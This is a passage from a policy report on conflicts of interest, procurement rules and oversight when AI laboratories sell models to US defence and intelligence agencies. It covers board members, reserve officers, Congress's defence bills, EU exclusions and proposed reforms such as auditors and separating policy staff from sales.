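Cyber Command's contract with OpenAI began in October 2025, about 20 months after Nakasone handed over the command. His one-year ban on contacting the command had ended by then, but the two-year lobbying ban for retired generals had not. Poulson does not report that Nakasone lobbied for the contract or had any part in it. OpenAI did not answer, so his reporting does not establish whether Nakasone stayed out of board discussions about the contract.

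As a director, Nakasone owes duties to OpenAI. Corporate law restricts him from using the board seat to enrich himself at the company's expense, but it largely does not address the possibility that long service at the NSA made him more sympathetic to the agency's view of surveillance. That experience might equally make him better at spotting poor safeguards, and no ethics rule is designed to measure either effect.

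**The Army Reserve executives.** In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were:

- Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer
- Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer
- Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer
- Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab

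Reserve officers count as special government employees while on active duty for training, so section 208 then applies to them and treats their employer's financial interests as their own. Without a waiver, Weil could not lawfully have advised the Army on a contract with OpenAI, nor Sankar on one with Palantir. The Army said the executives would not work on projects that could benefit them or their companies financially, and would not share information with their employers. If the Army enforces those limits, they resemble the firewall and recusal that the law would otherwise require.

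The limits are harder to apply to general advice. Toh and Ayoub quote Sankar's warning that the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China, which he blames on excessive regulation and bureaucracy. Sankar may well be right about slow procurement, but Palantir would also gain from faster purchasing. If a reservist expressed the same view to the Army when giving broad policy advice, section 208 would probably not apply, because the advice would not concern a particular matter.

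In August 2025 Anthropic set up a council of former officials and policy experts to advise it on national security and the public sector. Anthropic said the council would help the United States and its allies keep their lead in AI. The members include Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. Because they advise the company rather than the government, membership alone does not bring them under section 208 or require a waiver.

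Blunt left the Senate in January 2023, so his two-year post-employment ban on lobbying Congress ended before the council began. Cohen left the CIA in January 2025 and could not contact it on Anthropic's behalf for a year. Poulson reports that Anthropic had worked with the CIA since at least late 2023. If a specific agreement with Anthropic was under Cohen's responsibility in his last year at the agency, he could not represent the company on that agreement before January 2027. Poulson does not report that Cohen had any role in the work or has represented Anthropic to the agency. Either way, Cohen could lawfully advise Anthropic privately on what intelligence agencies want, provided he revealed no secrets.

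Anthropic also hired a former Palantir employee to lead its sales to US intelligence agencies, according to Poulson. Someone who moves from one supplier to another may know the agencies as well as a former official does, but the post-employment rules for officials do not cover that move.

### Whom the rules protect

Congress and the regulators designed the contracting rules to protect competition and the government's own interests. The Federal Register lists fairer competition, lower costs and greater public trust in procurement among the expected benefits of the 2025 proposal. Section 208 protects the government from officials who might put their own finances first. These rules can also help people under surveillance, since an impartial test is more likely to reveal that a model confuses one person with another.

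But none of these rules requires anyone to judge impartially how much surveillance is acceptable. Suppose all four laboratories jointly write a Pentagon test for analysing purchased location data and agree to count every refusal as a failure. If they are the only bidders, none has an advantage over the others. The test also measures what the Pentagon wants to buy. Even though companies that want to sell surveillance tools wrote the standard, a contracting officer could reasonably find no unfair advantage and accept the remaining risk of biased advice.

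A laboratory that loosened its published surveillance policy to win a contract would also fall outside the three classes. Impaired objectivity concerns a contractor's work for the government. People who rely on the policy to limit surveillance have no contract with the laboratory and no right under procurement law to its impartial judgement.

The rules could even work against a stricter limit. If Anthropic helped an agency write a requirement for surveillance safeguards that only Claude could meet, a competitor could complain of biased ground rules. The complaint might be justified, because a company can use a worthy requirement to shut out rivals. The agency would then have to show why it needed the safeguards, and the public's interest in privacy might be harder to defend as a purchasing need than speed or accuracy.

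The 2022 act comes closer to protecting the public in its example of consultants who simultaneously work for a regulatory agency and a company it regulates. A laboratory that the Commerce Department paid for advice on export risks would be in a similar position, since the department also controls the laboratory's exports. But no federal agency regulates the surveillance limits that AI suppliers set for their customers, so the example has no direct equivalent for those limits.

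Enforcement also depends largely on competitors. A losing bidder can challenge a contract award before the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, by arguing that the winner had an organisational conflict. Challengers need a direct economic interest in the contract, so a person cannot bring a challenge merely because the winner's model will search their location records. Bidders have less protection when the Pentagon uses an "other transaction" agreement, because the office will then usually consider only whether the Pentagon was entitled to use one.

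## Oversight by boards, employees, investors and legislatures

Procurement law gives people under surveillance no way to challenge an AI contract, so they depend on others to watch the supplier and the agency. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and stop the action while doing so still helps. Whoever holds that power must also answer for failing to use it. Most overseers of AI suppliers meet only part of this definition.

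| Overseer | What it can see | What it can stop | Interest in the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | What the company shares with it | Nothing directly; it can replace directors | No financial stake |
| OpenAI's safety and security committee | Safety processes and tests | The release of a model | Its parent foundation owns part of the business |
| Google's internal review | Proposed deals | Only what executives agree to stop | Works for the seller |
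| Employees | Their own projects | Nothing alone; they can refuse work or leave | Pay and shares |
| Investors | Company filings | Little, unless they control the votes | Direct |
| Inspectors general | Classified records | Nothing; they recommend | None, but they work inside the agency |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified counter-terrorism programmes | Nothing; it recommends | None |
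| Congressional committees | Classified briefings | Programmes, through law and funding | Indirect, through donors and local jobs |
| Courts | Evidence in a case | Unlawful acts | None |

### Boards and internal review

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the company's directors, but they do not approve contracts. If they objected to a surveillance deal, they could press the board and eventually replace directors, but an agency might have been using Claude for months by then. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

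Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a defence policy think tank, became a trustee in June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026). The Pentagon made its award to Anthropic a month later. Fontaine is well placed to understand an intelligence contract, but he may also see surveillance much as the officials who buy it do, even if he owns no shares in Anthropic.

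OpenAI's safety and security committee has more direct power. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee could require safety measures, up to halting a model's release. The committee may not be able to block a contract, though, because a surveillance deal may involve a model that is already on sale and works as intended. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI. After that month's restructuring the foundation held about a quarter of the business, so it gains when sales grow. Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director, joined the committee in 2024. Few directors are likely to know more about how surveillance goes wrong, but if the committee approved work for the NSA, the public could reasonably want someone else to review the decision.

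There is little public evidence that either body has examined a defence contract. Tillipman found no formal governance review behind OpenAI's March 2026 amendment, though directors can discuss a deal without announcing it.

Google asked a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to vet Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract to supply cloud computing to Israel's government. According to The Intercept, the consultants recommended withholding machine-learning tools from the Israeli military. They had no power to make Google follow their advice, and Google took the contract. A lawyer at Israel's finance ministry said that its terms did not let the suppliers refuse service to particular government bodies.

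### Employees

Employees have sometimes stopped a project. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. The protests of 2026 had smaller effects. The staff letter supporting Anthropic added to the backlash against OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, but OpenAI kept the agreement, with stricter wording. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March, objecting that surveillance and autonomous weapons had deserved more deliberation. In February hundreds of Google employees asked the company to disclose and end its work for ICE and CBP. Two months later Google reached its deal for classified networks.

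Competition may partly explain the difference. Google had few serious rivals for Maven's image analysis in 2018 and could give up the contract with little effect on its main business. By 2026 several laboratories were competing for the same customers, so a refusal was more likely to benefit a rival. Pay may also matter, because employees who own shares in a laboratory profit from its sales and could lose their jobs if they protest publicly.

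Most employees also know little more about classified work than outsiders do, and the engineers with security clearances who know more cannot discuss it in an open letter. Staff pressure therefore works best when it concerns public facts, such as published contract clauses.

### Investors

*Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, March 2026) reported that some of the company's investors held opposite views of the dispute. Two of the largest investors, Amazon and Google, also sell to the Pentagon, so they had their own reasons to want good relations with it. Google also competes with Anthropic and might gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

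Shareholders of listed companies can propose resolutions, but in the United States these are usually advisory. In May 2019 Amazon's shareholders voted on two proposals about the sale of its facial recognition software to governments. A proposal for an independent study of the risks to privacy and civil rights won 27.5 per cent of the vote, far more than the 2.4 per cent for a proposal to stop the sales.

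Either kind of proposal would struggle to pass at most of the laboratories. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of its votes, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. OpenAI has not sold shares to the public. A large minority vote can still embarrass a board, but investors who worry about surveillance usually have to show that it threatens the share price. After the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, other investors could argue that a strict limit is the greater threat to the share price.

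### Inspectors, privacy officials and courts

Every large US agency has an inspector general, an internal watchdog with access to classified records. The defence secretary can cite national security to stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating intelligence or military operations, but the inspector general must then tell Congress. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. Their offices continued to work, but inspectors general who expect to be fired for an unwelcome report are less independent than the law intends.

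The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counter-terrorism programmes for their effect on privacy. It cannot halt anything, but its detailed public reports on Section 702 gave Congress facts that the agencies had not published. In the same month as the inspectors' dismissal, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the five-seat board. This left one member, too few to take formal decisions such as opening a new review.

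Judges can stop an unlawful practice only if someone it harms brings a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists could not challenge Section 702 because they could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. A supplier can prove harm to itself much more easily. Anthropic did so in 2026, but its cases concerned the penalties it faced, not the privacy of people under surveillance.

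### Congress

Congressional committees come closest to real control, because they can demand classified briefings, change the law and withhold money. But according to Toh and Ayoub, they often lack basic facts about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and whether those systems work. The military's AI inventories are secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects as of 2023.

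Congress legislates mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that is among the few it passes every year. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs by several criteria, including safety, fairness and lawfulness. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, welcomed the requirement but called it "threadbare" beside the Biden administration's 2024 guidance, which specified risks to manage and called for independent review and ways for whistleblowers to report problems. But that guidance also let agencies waive many of its safeguards.

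The act also orders model contract terms for intelligence agencies' AI, meant to reduce their dependence on any one supplier. The terms are voluntary, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), but the law firm expects them to influence negotiations. They cover data rights and competition, so even an agency that adopted them all would not be agreeing to limit surveillance. The act also reduced what many contractors must disclose about their costs. It raised the threshold for certified pricing data from $2 million to $10 million and exempted "nontraditional" defence contractors, a category that Toh expects to include many technology firms.

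Another provision requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). An office assistant with a million users would meet this threshold, but an intelligence tool used by 300 analysts would not, even if it searched the records of millions of people.

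A statutory deadline does not guarantee that Congress will learn whether it was met. The act gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to set up a senior committee on advanced AI, but did not require it to announce that it had done so. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues found no public material showing whether the Pentagon had set up the committee. They think steady interest from even one or a few members of Congress can keep such work moving. Senator Jim Banks, for example, had written to Hegseth to request a briefing on the committee.

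Members of Congress have interests of their own. Anthropic has funded a political committee, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given to a rival one, and defence suppliers bring jobs to members' states. Some oversight is also secret. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a classified annex, so the public cannot tell whether it contains instructions to the agencies about frontier models. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026 lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" while technology companies offered ideas for keeping their federal contracts.

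### Bills introduced after the Anthropic dispute

The strictest detailed proposal is Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which she introduced in the U.S. Senate on 2 June. It would forbid the Pentagon to use AI on information about a US person in the United States for any of these purposes:

- identifying the person across datasets
- tracking the person or mapping their routines
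- analysing their contacts and movements
- giving them a risk score
- keeping a watchlist entry or dossier on them
- selecting them for investigation

An office that asked a model to name everyone at a protest from purchased phone records would break the first of these rules and probably several others, even if it had bought the data legally and the search was brief. The bill is therefore much stricter than OpenAI's published contract terms. The ban would also cover the NSA.

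The bill still has gaps. It does not apply to ICE, the FBI or the CIA, and it does not protect foreign students or visitors. It allows the analysis for cybersecurity, with the person's informed consent, and to protect military personnel or sites against a "specific, credible, and articulable threat". An office could use the third exception if protesters gathered outside a base. The last item on the list also ends with an exception for activity that federal law expressly authorises and that has a "lawful and documented predicate". Its position suggests that it qualifies only the selection of people for investigation, but an agency's lawyers could argue that it qualifies the whole list.

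Before the Pentagon first deployed AI for any permitted analysis of this kind, an official of at least under-secretary rank would have to approve it in writing. That official would work for the Pentagon, which is also the buyer. The Pentagon would normally have to notify the armed services committees 15 days in advance, once for each category of application rather than for each search.

Suppliers would also have to report stolen model weights and tampering to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and dangerous model behaviour within seven days. The list of reportable incidents does not include an agency's misuse of a model, though the defence secretary could add it. Unless that happened, the bill would not require a laboratory that discovered a forbidden search to tell anyone about it.

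Gillibrand's bill went to the Armed Services Committee, which preferred a milder text. On 10 June the committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill, whose AI language largely follows a proposal by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), this text protects people against domestic surveillance less specifically than the other Democratic senators' proposals. Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly had introduced bills on military AI within a few weeks of one another. The Republican majority accepted the Coons-Reed language, which may explain why that language concentrates on human judgement over weapons, an idea already in the Pentagon's own directive.

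The draft would make the Pentagon record AI failures and near misses, and would give its independent testing office more to check. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), also has sections on three subjects that were at issue in the laboratories' dealings with the Pentagon: information about supply chain risk, the reporting of other transaction agreements, and the jobs senior defence officials take after leaving government.

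By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate version had cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress had not enacted a final text by early December. Any surveillance limit would have to survive negotiations between the chambers and get the president's signature.

The administration has been moving in the other direction. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth declared that "speed wins". A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. For civilian agencies, the GSA's proposed clause would give the government a licence to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and forbid refusals based on a contractor's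 own policies. The GSA took comments on the draft in spring 2026. If it adopted the clause in that form, a laboratory that sold through the GSA could no longer rely on its usage policy to restrict lawful surveillance. Congress could still restrict surveillance by statute, because the clause would cover only lawful uses.

### The European exclusions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI much more broadly than any US federal law, but it does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private suppliers as well as state bodies, so a laboratory that built a tool only for a European intelligence agency would have no obligations under the act for that tool.

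The act does apply to police and immigration authorities. It prohibits building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet, and it restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. It treats many uses of AI in policing, migration and border control as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, records and human oversight. A European equivalent of ICE's ELITE would probably have to meet some of those duties. If an intelligence agency gave its tool to the police, the exclusion would not cover police use of it.

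The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty excludes national defence. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect national security interests, provided those activities respect international law, including human rights obligations. The United States signed in 2024 but is not bound by the treaty's terms unless it ratifies it.

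European governments kept these exclusions because the EU's treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state. As in the United States, the most detailed public rules on AI therefore do not cover the agencies with the greatest capacity for surveillance.

### Reform proposals

A statutory limit on bulk analysis would bind every supplier and survive a change of chief executive. Gillibrand's version would cover only AI, so the Pentagon could fairly object that an analyst could still run the same search with ordinary database software. An office might also ask a model to write the code, run it without the model, and argue that no AI had processed anyone's records. Congress could avoid the problem by restricting the search or the purchase of data, whatever tool the agency uses. The warrant bill that the House passed in 2024 took that approach to purchases. Such a restriction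 would also slow down investigators with a good reason to look, so it would need an emergency exception. On balance it is the strongest of the proposals, because it doesn't depend on a supplier's willingness to enforce anything.

Someone still has to check compliance with a statute. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and that Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Such access would reveal little about classified use, because Anthropic's own employees could not see what analysts asked Claude.

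The auditors promised under the White House accord of September 2026 may face the same obstacle. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to hire them by the end of the year, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, may determine whether the auditors examine government work. Without clearances, they could review how a company approves sales to agencies, but not the searches themselves.

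Cleared auditors could do both, but the agency under audit would normally control their access, as it does for a supplier's cleared staff. Congress could reduce this problem by choosing and paying the auditors itself and giving them a legal right to see the logs. The agencies would still object to the risk of leaks, though that risk would be smaller with one permanent team than with a series of commercial firms.

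Laboratories could publish their policy exceptions without waiting for Congress. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose allowing the contents of records of important decisions to be kept secret, but never their existence. This rule would suit policy exceptions well. A laboratory might disclose that it had granted an intelligence agency one exception to its ban on tracking, who approved it and when it expires, while keeping the mission secret. But a company with few rules has few exceptions to report. xAI could truthfully publish a count of zero, and a stricter laboratory could lower its own count by loosening its general policy. Readers would therefore need to see the policy and the main contract terms alongside the exceptions.

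The easiest reform is to separate the staff who write surveillance policy from those who sell to agencies. US investment banks had to make a similar separation in 2003, after regulators found that their analysts had praised shares to win business for colleagues. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the person who challenges a decision to have pay and promotion that don't depend on its approval. At a laboratory, nobody who reviews policy exceptions could then receive a bonus tied to government revenue.

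Separating reviewers from sales would not help much if the chief executive could overrule the reviewers in private. Amodei negotiated with the Pentagon himself and Altman defended OpenAI's deal to his staff, so both men were responsible for the sale and for the limits on it. A laboratory could require its chief executive to give the board written reasons for overruling a reviewer. Policy staff would also need regular contact with the engineers who work with agencies, or they would write rules for uses they did not understand.
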